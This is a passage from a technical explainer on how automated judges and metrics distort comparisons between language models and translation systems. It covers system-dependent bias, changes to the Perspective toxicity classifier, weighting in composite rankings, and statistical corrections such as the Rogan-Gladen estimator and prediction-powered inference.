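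The mathematics result is in some ways more worrying. The two models were practically equal, yet both judges reported a statistically significant lead for Qwen. J was moderate for both models, and the confidence intervals for the difference in J included zero, so an evaluator who tested for unequal judge quality would have found no clear sign of it. When two systems are nearly tied, even a small difference in signed error can make one falsely appear better.

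The judge's error rates can also differ between prompts to the same model. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six language models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, then sent follow-up prompts. A neutral follow-up asked the model to reconsider, while others expressed confidence in the model or insisted that the thing was real. An automatic scorer that combined rules with a language model labelled whether each response made an unsupported claim about the invented thing.

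The scorer's F1 was 0.916 on a balanced sample of 288 responses, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt (1 mistake in 38 responses) to 33.3% under another (7 mistakes in 21). The differences between prompts were not statistically significant.

A second, more conclusive test compared responses to different follow-ups within each of 300 combinations of model and question. By the scorer's measure, a follow-up that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over the neutral one. By a separate rater's measure, the increase was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The scorer's estimate was therefore 7.0 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 12.8. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both raters, and one of them hardly changed, from −16.3 to −16.7 points. So a scorer can be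 adequate for one comparison in a study and misleading for another. The separate rater was also a language model, so the 7.0 points measure disagreement between two automatic raters, not error against human labels.

Crayton also points out that a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity on two systems still makes different signed errors when their true rates differ. That is why the judge with equal error rates on both systems overrated the two systems above by 6 and 10 points. This unequal bias can only shrink the measured difference between the systems. The difference can reverse only if the judge's error rates differ between systems or the judge is worse than guessing.

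### A separate curve for each system

Sensitivity and specificity describe judges that accept or reject. Many trained judges give a score instead, especially in machine translation, where researchers call them *metrics*. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) presents a way to measure how much a metric's error depends on the system it scores. The paper's main example is XCOMET, a model trained to predict translation quality. The cancellation argument is the same as for classifiers. The comparison is supposed to be fair because one metric scores every system.

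Researchers usually assess a metric by its correlation with human ratings, which shows whether higher scores go with better translations. A fair comparison also requires that a given score mean the same quality whichever system produced the translation. Von Däniken and colleagues therefore estimate a separate curve for each system, showing the average human rating of its translations at each metric score. If a given score corresponds to the same average rating for every system, the curves coincide.

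Suppose people rate translations on a scale where zero is perfect, and translations with a metric score of 0.90 get an average rating of −2 when they come from system A and −4 when they come from system B. A single curve for both systems would convert a score of 0.90 into a rating of −3, which underrates A by one point and overrates B by one point. This could happen even if the metric ranked the translations within each system perfectly.

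The *expected deviation* of a system extends this comparison to all its texts:

expected deviation = average rating predicted by the common curve − average human rating

A negative value means the metric underrates the system. A metric's *SysDep* score is the difference between its highest and lowest expected deviations.

The data came from the 2023 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where researchers compare translation systems each year. For the 15 systems that translated from Chinese to English, XCOMET's expected deviations ran from −0.82 to 2.00, so its SysDep score was 2.82. Human raters there usually deducted one point for a minor error and five for a major one. If they rated the most underrated and the most overrated system equally, XCOMET's scores for them would still differ by 2.82 points, or almost three minor errors per passage.

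The ranking changed as well. The two systems that people rated highest swapped places, and the one they rated lowest rose from 15th to 12th. Much of the order stayed the same, so a high correlation between the two rankings would not have revealed the problem. But people often consult a leaderboard to learn which system is best, and here the metric ranked the wrong system first.

Some of the spread may be noise. SysDep is the difference between the largest and smallest deviations, so it tends to grow with the number of systems. If all 15 systems had the same true deviation and each estimate had a standard error of 0.2, the expected spread would still be about 0.7. Von Däniken and colleagues compared the differences between systems with the variation within single systems, and the result for English to German was inconclusive. Each deviation is also relative to the other systems in the data,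 so if most systems share a flaw that the metric does not detect, none of the flawed systems will appear overrated by much.

No one seems to have repeated the SysDep calculation on data from later WMT competitions, so it is unclear whether newer metrics treat systems more evenly. The organisers still seem to see a problem. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) ranked systems by automatic metrics but warned that the ranking might be biased towards systems that use such metrics to choose among their own candidate translations. The organisers treated the later human evaluation as the official result. For the 2026 competition, *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would evaluate every system, with no preselection by automatic metrics. With preselection, a system that the metrics underrate may never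 get the human evaluation that would correct its score.

*JuStRank* (Gera, 2025) argues that tests on single responses overlook a judge's bias for or against particular systems, so it compares each judge's ranking of systems with a ranking based on human preferences. The kind of test can change which judge looks best. In the WMT evaluation of metrics described in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025), large language models did well at comparing systems, while older metrics that use a reference translation did better on single segments.

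### Favouritism in preference ratings

In some evaluations, a judge compares two systems' outputs for the same input and either chooses the better one or declares a tie, so neither system gets its own score. *Favi-Score* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same research group, proposes a measure of system-dependent error for this setting. It starts from the observation that every mistake helps one of the two systems. A judge that is wrong 10% of the time may spread its mistakes evenly between the systems, or it may make all of them in favour of the same one.

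They give each mistake a cost. Turning a loss for the first system into a win costs 2, because it changes the margin between wins and losses by two. Turning a loss into a tie, or a tie into a win, costs 1. Mistakes in favour of the second system have the same costs with a minus sign. The Favi-Score is the average cost per mistake, so it lies between −2 and 2. It can also be calculated from the totals:

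Favi-Score = (judged margin − human margin) ÷ number of mistakes

In one of their examples, people compare two systems on 1,000 inputs. The first system wins 600 times and loses 300 times, with 100 ties. The judge gives it 470 wins, 220 losses and 310 ties, and disagrees with people on 480 inputs. The margin falls from 300 to 250, so the Favi-Score is −50 ÷ 480, or about −0.10. This judge is right only 52% of the time, but its mistakes favor the two systems almost equally, and the first system still wins by a wide margin.

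If the score is zero, the two margins are equal and the judge must pick the same winner as people do. The reverse does not hold, because a judge can favour a system that would have won anyway. Von Däniken and colleagues add that metrics with a low Favi-Score tend to preserve the correct ranking however often they are wrong. However, the effect on the margin is the score multiplied by the number of mistakes, so a low score can still matter when mistakes are frequent. In the example, a score of −0.10 moved the margin by 5% of all comparisons, enough to change the winner if the systems had been closer. A judge that makes a single mistake in 1,000 comparisons can have a score of 2 and do almost no harm. An evaluator should therefore look at the change in margin as well as the Favi-Score.

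Measured by the Favi-Score, every metric tested on chatbots, summaries and translations showed some favouritism, with the least in translation and the most in summarisation. The score tended to be larger when a metric picked the wrong winner from a pair of systems (the rank correlation between the score's size and picking the right winner was −0.25). A metric's accuracy on single comparisons gave almost no indication of how one-sided its mistakes were, with a correlation of −0.01 between accuracy and the Favi-Score.

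In the 2022 English-to-German translation data, people ranked a human translation and a commercial system, Online-W, highest. COMET-22, a widely used trained metric, ranked the human translation much lower and a system called QUARTZ disproportionately high. COMET-22 disfavoured the human translation against every other system. BLEU and a prompted version of GPT-3.5 also disfavoured it. On these data, the GPT-3.5 judge agreed with people on single comparisons more often than the other metrics did, at 35%, but it also had the highest average favouritism.

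Ties complicate these results. People often judge two outputs equally good, but a metric that scores to many decimal places almost never gives two texts the same score. This is probably why BERTScore agreed with people on only 5% of comparisons between individual summaries for faithfulness to the source, yet correctly identified the better system in 79% of system pairs.

A judge that breaks ties can also appear to favour one system. People preferred Online-W to another system, JDExploreAcademy, in 24.1% of cases and preferred JDExploreAcademy in 18.6%, a margin of 5.5 points. COMET-22 gave Online-W a margin of 15.3 points, which the paper presents as an exaggeration of its lead. But dividing all the ties in the same proportion as the human preferences would have produced a margin of about 13 points. Most of the exaggeration may therefore come from the missing ties, and only a little from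 any preference for Online-W's style. A fairer test would count metric scores as tied when they differ by less than some minimum.

### How to check a comparison

The most direct check is to have people label a sample of texts from every system in the comparison. The sample should be random, cover the same inputs for each system, and hide from the annotators which system wrote which text. Labeling only the difficult cases gives the wrong error rates, even though these cases reveal the most mistakes. When Crayton selected difficult responses, 67% of the scorer's positive labels under the neutral prompt were correct, compared with 96% in the balanced sample.

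The evaluator can then calculate the judge's sensitivity, specificity and signed error separately for each system. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J, with confidence intervals. A large difference in J is a clear warning, but the mathematics example shows that the comparison can still be distorted when the difference is small. Signed error is a more direct measure, because the difference between two systems' signed errors is exactly how much the judge distorts the comparison. For CEFR levels, the equivalent is the average of the judged level minus the human level.

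Detecting unequal errors takes a fair number of labels. Crayton estimates that finding a 10-point difference in false-positive rates, when the rates are around 20 to 30%, requires about 292 texts per condition that truly lack the property. With 200 labelled texts per system, the estimated difference in signed errors in the worked example above would be about 11.5 points, give or take 9. That is enough to show that the judge favours system two, but not to measure precisely by how much.

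The same 400 labels could also be used to compare the systems directly, using human judgments alone, with a margin of error of about 10 points. With a judge this poor, the thousands of extra texts it can score add little. They help more when the judge makes fewer mistakes, and a later section describes how to combine human labels with the judge's labels to correct the scores.

If correction is not possible, the evaluator should report only differences larger than the spread of deviations. Suppose five systems have signed errors between +2 and +8 points. The judge can distort the comparison of any two by at most 6 points, so a measured lead of 10 points must reflect a real difference, apart from sampling error, while a lead of 4 points could be entirely due to the judge. SysDep serves the same purpose for scores. On the Chinese-to-English data, two systems' XCOMET scores would have to differ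 by more than 2.82 points, after conversion to the human scale, for their ranking to be reliable. This rule is strict, because most pairs of systems have deviations closer together than the two extremes. An evaluator interested in only one pair can instead use the difference between those two systems' deviations, with its margin of error.

Adding more judges is a weak check because judges can make the same errors. Fiedler's two judges made the same error in biology even though they came from different developers. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports that prompted judges tend to disagree with human voters on the same comparisons as one another, and that a majority vote of five judges was no better than the best single judge. When two judges rank the systems differently, at least one of them is wrong, but a matching ranking may reflect a shared bias.

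The spread also applies only to systems whose texts people have labelled. A new system may write differently from the others, and the judge's errors on its texts could fall outside the old range. The evaluator therefore needs a labelled sample of its texts before adding it to a leaderboard. Updating the judge raises a similar problem for every system already on the list.

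## What happens when the judge is updated or its score is combined with others?

When a provider retrains a judge between two evaluations, the two sets of scores come from different classifiers with the same name. The best-documented case is Perspective, the toxicity classifier that many researchers have used to compare language models.

### How researchers used Perspective

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017 as a free online service that scores short texts from 0 to 1 for toxicity, with separate scores for properties such as insults, threats and profanity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of the conversation. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the service,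 including 61 that evaluated language models with it. They also found that annotators of the training data could label a comment toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away, although the definition requires both.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a sample in which half of the comments were toxic. The score therefore does not give the probability that a comment is toxic in ordinary use. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated for that sample, a score of 0.5 on a forum where 5% of comments are toxic would mean a 5% chance of toxicity.

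The standard test of a language model's toxicity uses RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset from 2020. Its creators took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's range, and split each one into a prompt and a continuation. An evaluator has a model write 25 new continuations of each prompt and scores them with Perspective. A text counts as toxic if its score is above 0.5. There are three common summary measures:

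- *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. It describes the worst case.
- *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.
- *Toxic fraction* is the share of all continuations that are toxic.

Suppose a model writes 25 continuations of a prompt, 24 of them harmless and one that Perspective scores at 0.52. If an update to Perspective lowers that score to 0.48, the maximum score hardly changes, but the prompt no longer counts as one that led to toxic text.

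### The same texts, scored again

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the texts in RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, as about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. Of the 25,000 full sentences that originally scored 0.75 or more, about 5,000 still did.

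Many of these changes were clearly improvements. The score for the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. One prompt with an obvious obscenity rose from 0.11 to 0.89. The new version was probably the better judge, but its scores were not comparable with the old ones. A language model tested in 2023 would have looked less toxic than one tested in 2020, even if both had written the same texts.

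The update also changed which prompts counted as toxic, which affects results because evaluators report them separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues first rescored only the continuations and kept the old prompt labels, as most researchers did. The models looked less toxic than in the published results. When they rescored the prompts too, the models looked more toxic again. For Aleph Alpha's Luminous Supreme, the fraction of toxic continuations rose from 2.7% to 3.0% after non-toxic prompts and from 8.5% to 11.7% after toxic ones.

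Both figures rose even though the continuations and their scores stayed the same. This is probably because the prompts that moved were the mildest in the toxic group but harsher than most in the non-toxic group, so moving them raised the average in both.

### Changes in rankings

HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, tests language models on many tasks, including RealToxicityPrompts. Its maintainers added new models over time and kept the scores of the earlier ones. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, the toxic fraction changed for 13 of them, and 24 changed rank. The table shows some of the models, with rank 1 as the least toxic:

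| Model | Published toxic fraction | Rescored | Published rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 10.7% | 9.0% | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 10.4% | 9.5% | 32 | 27 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 31 | 34 |
| Microsoft TNLGv2 7B | 9.6% | 9.6% | 30 | 32 |

The models' scores were so close that a drop of 1.7 percentage points moved text-curie-001 up 12 places. Microsoft's model and text-davinci-002 fell in the ranking although their scores had not changed. The models with the lowest toxicity mostly kept their places. HELM was only about six months old at the time.

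Updates can also make a new method look better than it is. UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity while a model writes, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% in its own paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts a few months later, the figure was 23.6%. They found no announcement from Perspective that would explain such a large drop. The UDDIA paper had also copied the scores of competing methods from a 2021 paper, so different versions of Perspective had probably scored the texts it compared. After everything was rescored, UDDIA looked worse relative to the other methods than in the original comparison, so part of its published advantage may have come from an update to Perspective.

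### Rescoring and control sets

Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce all of them. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers publish the texts their models generate, with the scores and the date of scoring. Anyone comparing a new method with an old one should rescore the old texts, or treat the published score as outdated if those texts are unavailable.

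One recommendation for benchmarks that keep adding models is to use a *control set*, a fixed collection of texts that the evaluator rescores each time a new model arrives. If its scores have changed, the evaluator should rescore every earlier model. If some models can't be rescored, the evaluator should mark their results as outdated or remove them.

An unchanged classifier gives the same text the same score, apart from tiny numerical differences, so a clear change in even one score reveals an update. But a small control set can miss an update that affects few texts. If an update changes 1% of scores, a control set of 300 random texts has about a 5% chance of containing none of the affected texts. It also helps to include outputs from the benchmarked systems, because an update may affect those outputs differently from other texts.

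A control set can show that rescoring is necessary, but it can't replace rescoring. Subtracting the average change from every old score assumes that the update affected all systems equally, and the methods in the UDDIA comparison did not all shift by the same proportion. A control set also can't show whether the new version is more accurate unless people have labelled the texts in it.

### The end of Perspective

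Rescoring with Perspective will soon be impossible. The service is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as its last day. Jigsaw stopped taking requests from new users after February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It attributes the shutdown to more capable AI and less demand for a separate toxicity service.

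Hartmann and colleagues have published the scores that Perspective gave to 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026. Perspective has no public version number, so they recorded the time of each request instead. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where it differs from Perspective. But the archive can't provide Perspective scores for text from future models, so those models will have no directly comparable score.

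Evaluators have several alternatives, none of which is a direct replacement:

- Detoxify is an open classifier trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it largely shares Perspective's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 categories. Users request the "latest" model, so OpenAI can change the judge without any change in its name.
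- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models from Meta and Google that take a written policy as part of their input. Two evaluators with different policies may therefore measure different things with the same model.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier has both a fixed, citable version and a clear statement of what it measures. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open models reported alongside them. They also ask researchers who use a prompted judge to publish its settings and instructions.

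An evaluator who downloads a model can keep using the same version and avoid unannounced updates. The TSAR judge can be downloaded. But a fixed toxicity classifier goes out of date as people invent new slurs and coded expressions, so evaluators will sometimes need to replace it. Before they do, they should score the same outputs from every system with both the old judge and the new one, so that readers can tell how much of a change in the scores comes from the judge.

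### How the TSAR ranking combined three scores

A system's published score can also change when its text and the judge stay the same, if the score depends on the other systems in the ranking. The TSAR competition used such a score to combine three measures:

- RMSE between the target level and the level assigned by the CEFR judge
- similarity in meaning between the system's text and the original
- similarity in meaning between the system's text and a teacher's simplified version

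Both similarity scores came from MeaningBERT, a model trained on people's ratings of how well a simplified text keeps the original meaning. Level and meaning can conflict, because copying the original keeps all of its meaning but does not make the text easier.

The organisers could not average the raw values because RMSE varied much more than similarity. Across the middle 80% of the 48 submissions, RMSE spanned about 0.83 and each similarity score about 0.10. Even with a nominal weight of 50%, RMSE would have contributed almost 90% of the combined range.

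Alva-Manchego and colleagues therefore adapted AUTORANK, a method that Kocmi and colleagues used for the 2025 machine translation competition. It has four steps.

1. *Scale each measure.* This step, called *median-interpercentile scaling*, subtracts the median of all submissions and divides by the distance between two percentiles:

   scaled value = (value − median) ÷ (upper percentile − lower percentile)

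Alva-Manchego and colleagues do not say which percentiles they used, but the 10th and 90th reproduce their published results. Kocmi and colleagues use the 25th percentile and the maximum so that very weak systems have less effect on the scale.

2. *Reverse the sign of RMSE*, so that higher is better for all three measures.

3. *Take a weighted average.* RMSE has a weight of 0.500, similarity to the original 0.167, and similarity to the teacher's version 0.333. The organisers wanted level and meaning to count equally. They gave the teacher's version twice the weight of the original because similarity to it generally agrees better with experts' judgments of simplification.

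4. *Convert the averages to a scale from 1 to N*, where N is the number of submissions:

   AUTORANK = 1 + (N − 1) × (best average − own average) ÷ (best average − worst average)

AUTORANK gives a submission's position between the best and worst submissions, not its actual rank. In the TSAR results, one submission with extremely low similarity scores received 48, while the other 47 received between 1 and 19.03. The submission in 13th place has an AUTORANK of 7.48. Without the outlier, it would still have come 13th, but its AUTORANK would have been about 17. The scaling in the first step limits the effect of outliers, but the last step brings that effect back because it depends on the worst average.

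### How a change of weights can reverse a ranking

Three real submissions, from the teams Archaeology, taskGen and SQUREL, show how much depends on the weights. The last two rows of the table are the figures needed for scaling, calculated from the published results:

| | RMSE | Similarity to original | Similarity to teacher's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archaeology | 0.122 | 0.779 | 0.804 |
| taskGen | 0.628 | 0.856 | 0.826 |
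| SQUREL | 1.153 | 0.979 | 0.819 |
| Median of all 48 | 0.632 | 0.8255 | 0.803 |
| 10th to 90th percentile | 0.828 | 0.1067 | 0.1043 |

Archaeology's RMSE scales to (0.122 − 0.632) ÷ 0.828 = −0.62, which becomes 0.62 when the sign is reversed. With the official weights, its average is

0.500 × 0.62 + 0.167 × (−0.44) + 0.333 × 0.01 = 0.24

The next table shows the scaled values for all three submissions, with their averages under the official weights and under equal weights:

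| | Level (RMSE) | Original | Teacher's version | Official weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archaeology | 0.62 | −0.44 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| taskGen | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| SQUREL | −0.63 | 1.44 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.32 |

Equal weights reverse the order completely. Kocmi and colleagues also weight their translation metrics equally, but here equal weights would reward SQUREL, which seems to have changed the original texts very little. Its texts were almost identical in meaning to the originals, and its RMSE was well above the 0.71 that a system would get by always writing at A2.

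The weights express how much loss of meaning an evaluator would accept for better control of the level, and data about the judge cannot determine that. The evaluator can still report how sensitive the result is to the weights. If similarity to the teacher's version keeps twice the weight of similarity to the original, Archaeology stays ahead of SQUREL as long as the level's weight is at least 37%.

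### What normalisation cannot do

Normalisation gives the measures similar ranges, but it doesn't make equal differences equally important. With the official TSAR weights, lowering RMSE by 0.1 improves the combined score as much as raising similarity to the teacher's version by about 0.02. That ratio comes from the weights and from how much the 48 submissions differed on each measure, not from a judgment about what matters to learners.

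The exchange rate therefore changes when other systems join or leave. Dividing by the range can change the order of the systems, but subtracting the median can't, because it shifts every system's score by the same amount. If additional submissions with poor control of the level had widened the RMSE range from 0.83 to more than 1.33, taskGen would have overtaken Archaeology, even with the same texts, judge and weights. The maintainers of a growing leaderboard can avoid this by fixing the medians and ranges at the start.

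Scaling can also magnify noise. If all systems preserved meaning equally well and their similarity scores differed only by chance, scaling would stretch those differences to about the same range as the real differences in level. Both would then have equal weight in the final average.

Scaling also doesn't remove a judge's bias towards particular systems. Suppose the CEFR judge's errors lowered Archaeology's RMSE by 0.2 but left taskGen's unchanged. After scaling and weighting, this would add 0.12 to Archaeology's average, about as much as its lead over taskGen.

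Combining judges helps only if their errors differ. Both TSAR similarity scores came from MeaningBERT, so an error in that model could affect both scores, which together carry half of the total weight. In translation, Kocmi and colleagues usually combine three trained metrics with two prompted judges, and they warn that different trained metrics' scores are often highly correlated.

A combined score can also hide disagreement between judges. For translation from English to Egyptian Arabic, the prompted judge based on GPT-4.1 gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest score of all 37 systems, but the three trained metrics rated it much lower. It came eighth overall, and that rank does not show whether its translations were mediocre or the judges disagreed about them.

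Both competitions published the separate scores, so readers can check such cases and try other weights. A system that is better on every measure stays ahead with any non-negative weights. When two systems lead on different measures, evaluators should state the range of weights for which the ranking holds.

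## How can a judge's known errors be corrected?

Rescaling and reweighting scores leave a judge's errors in place, but an evaluator who knows how often the judge errs can estimate how people would have judged the set of texts as a whole. This requires a *calibration set*, a sample of texts with both human and judge labels. The corrections use only these labels, so the mathematics is the same for trained and prompted judges, although most recent papers discuss prompted ones.

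### From 66% back to 60%

The judge in the first section had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it reported a success rate of 66% where the truth was 60%. Solving the formula for the measured rate for the true rate *p* gives

*p* = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*p* = (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.36 ÷ 0.60 = 0.60

This judge would accept 30% of the stories if none met their targets and 90% if all did. It accepted 66%, which is 36 points into that 60-point range, so an estimated 60% of the stories met their targets.

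Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and statisticians call it the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language model evaluation. The estimator corrects only the total, so the evaluator still doesn't know which 120 bad stories the judge let through.

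The formula can also give impossible rates. If the judge accepted only 25% of a system's stories, the corrected rate would be −8%. Lee and colleagues replace negative values with 0, but a result well below zero also means that the judge's specificity on these texts is probably not 0.7.

### Correcting several levels at once

For CEFR levels, the full confusion matrix takes the place of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose teachers' labels on a calibration set show that a judge behaves as follows:

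| True level | Judged A2 | Judged B1 | Judged B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| B1 | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| B2 | 0% | 30% | 70% |

An evaluator asks a system for A2 stories, and the judge labels 51% of them A2, 36% B1 and 13% B2. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the true shares of the three levels, each column of the matrix gives an equation:

0.8*a* + 0.1*b* = 0.51

0.2*a* + 0.7*b* + 0.3*c* = 0.36

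0.2*b* + 0.7*c* = 0.13

The solution is *a* = 0.60, *b* = 0.30 and *c* = 0.10. When the evaluator recalculates the usual measures from these shares, exact accuracy rises from 51% to 60%, adjacent accuracy rises from 87% to 90%, and the RMSE falls from 0.94 to 0.84.

Solving the equations amounts to multiplying the judged shares by the inverse of a matrix. For B1, the inverse gives

true B1 share = −0.42 × judged A2 + 1.70 × judged B1 − 0.73 × judged B2

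These weights magnify chance variation. If one story in a hundred moved from judged B2 to judged B1, the corrected B1 share would rise by 2.4 points.

Lee and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 conference papers on a six-level scale from "strong reject" to "strong accept", a judge that overused the middle levels, and 200 calibration labels. The judge put an average of 312 papers at "weak accept", where 250 belonged, and the correction lowered that average to 265. The correction helped less for "weak reject", where the true number was 300, the judge's average was 322 and the corrected average was 280. The corrected count also varied by about 37 papers from run to run, and the raw count by about 11, so a single corrected count for "weak reject" would usually be further from the true number than the uncorrected one.

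A six-level matrix contains 30 error rates, and estimating each row requires enough human-labelled texts at that level. The TSAR judge recognised none of the three A1 documents in its test set. If it labels A1 texts exactly as it labels A2 texts, the two rows are identical, so the matrix has no inverse and no calculation can separate the two levels. Lee and colleagues suggest reducing the number of rates to estimate by merging rare levels or by assuming that the judge never errs by more than a certain number of levels.

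### How precise is the corrected rate?

In practice, sensitivity and specificity are estimates, and their uncertainty carries over into the corrected rate. Let *r* be the measured rate among *n* judged texts, and let the calibration set contain *n*₁ good texts and *n*₀ bad ones. With *J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

(1 ÷ *J*) × √[ *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *p*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*n*₁ + (1 − *p*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*n*₀ ]

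With 1,000 judged stories and 100 human labels of each kind, the three terms under the square root are 0.00022, 0.00032 and 0.00034. The square root of their sum is 0.030, and dividing that by 0.6 gives a standard error of 0.050. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, or about ±0.10. Lee and colleagues' full formula, which adds small adjustments to make the interval more reliable when there are few labels, gives a range from 50% to 70%.

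Without correction, the usual interval around the judge's 66% would run from 63% to 69%, which is much narrower than the corrected one but excludes the true value. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with the same sensitivity and specificity, uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

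A corrected rate can still be further from the truth than a raw one. In the example, the raw rate is typically off by about 6.2 points, nearly all from bias, and the corrected rate by about 5.0 points, all from chance. With only 50 human labels of each kind, the corrected rate would typically be off by 6.5 points. At a true rate of 75%, where this judge's two kinds of error cancel, correction could only add noise. But the evaluator can't know in advance whether correction will make the estimate worse, and only the corrected interval properly reflects the uncertainty.

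Even with an unlimited number of judged texts, the interval would shrink only to about ±0.08, because only the first term under the root would disappear. The remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels, and halving it would take four times as many labels.

The split between good and bad texts also matters. When few texts are good, the judge's errors on bad texts dominate the total, so labels of bad texts are worth more. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten texts of each kind and then set the ratio of bad to good texts at

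(1/*r* − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) ÷ (1 − sensitivity)]

For the running example this comes to 0.89, which is close to an even split. The method suits evaluators who already have human-labelled texts and need judge labels for some of them. Evaluators starting from unlabelled texts would first have to pay a person to find the bad ones.

### When are human labels alone better?

Using the example's 200 human labels on a random sample of the system's stories, without a judge, would have given a more precise estimate. At a true rate of 60%, the interval would be about ±0.07, compared with ±0.10 when the 200 labels are combined with the judge's 1,000 verdicts.

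Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan-Gladen correction does better. With many human labels and an unlimited supply of judged texts, it has the lower variance if

*p*(1 − *p*) × *J*² ≥ *p* × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity × (1 − specificity)

For the judge in the example, the left side is 0.086 and the right side is 0.138, so human labels alone are better no matter how many stories the judge scores. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85.4% for the judge to help, and 85.4% is enough only when half of the texts are good. When 90% are good, both must be about 93%.

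Whether a judge meets the condition depends on the task as well as the judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The judges had to predict the votes in comparisons involving one model, Alpaca-13B. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini, a much smaller model, did meet it on AlpacaEval, another collection of human preferences, when estimating how often people preferred GPT-4's answers.

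A calibration set is more useful when it can serve many systems. Suppose an evaluator wants to compare 20 prompts and can collect 2,000 human labels. Dividing the labels among the prompts gives 100 labels and an interval of about ±0.10 for each prompt. Pooling them into one calibration set, with 1,000 labels of each kind, and having the judge classify 1,000 stories per prompt narrows each interval to about ±0.06. The narrower intervals are valid only if the judge has the same error rates on every prompt's output.

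### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction starts from the size of the judge's net error, without separating false acceptances from false rejections. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). The evaluator has people label a random sample of the texts and calculates

estimate = judged rate in the large set + (human rate − judged rate) in the labelled sample

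Suppose the judge accepts 66% of 1,000 stories. In a separate random sample of 200 from the same system, people accept 61% and the judge accepts 68%. The judge's rate is 7 points too high on the sample, so the estimate of the share people would accept is 66 − 7 = 59%.

This estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, but a very poor judge adds so much noise that the human labels alone would be more precise. The *tuned* version, often called PPI++, avoids this by deciding how much weight to give the judge:

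estimate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (judged rate in the large set − judged rate in the sample)

With *λ* = 0, only the human labels count, and with *λ* = 1 this is ordinary PPI. The best value is

*λ* = covariance of human and judge labels ÷ [(1 + sample size ÷ size of the large set) × variance of judge labels]

For the judge in the example, *λ* is about 0.53, so the estimate is 0.61 + 0.53 × (0.66 − 0.68), or about 60%. The judge accepted a slightly higher share of the sample than of the large set, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many good stories, so the formula lowers the human rate a little.

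*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table shows 95% intervals, in percentage points, calculated from these formulas for 200 randomly sampled human labels, 1,000 judged texts and a true rate of 60%.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Human labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | Tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
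| 0.95 and 0.95 | ±6.8 | ±4.8 | ±4.3 | ±3.9 |
| 0.90 and 0.70 | ±6.8 | ±9.9 | ±6.5 | ±5.6 |
| 0.70 and 0.60 | ±6.8 | ±24.0 | ±8.6 | ±6.5 |

So the 85% threshold applies to the Rogan-Gladen correction, not to judges in general. With the best possible *λ*, the tuned estimate is never less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone, although a weak judge adds very little precision.

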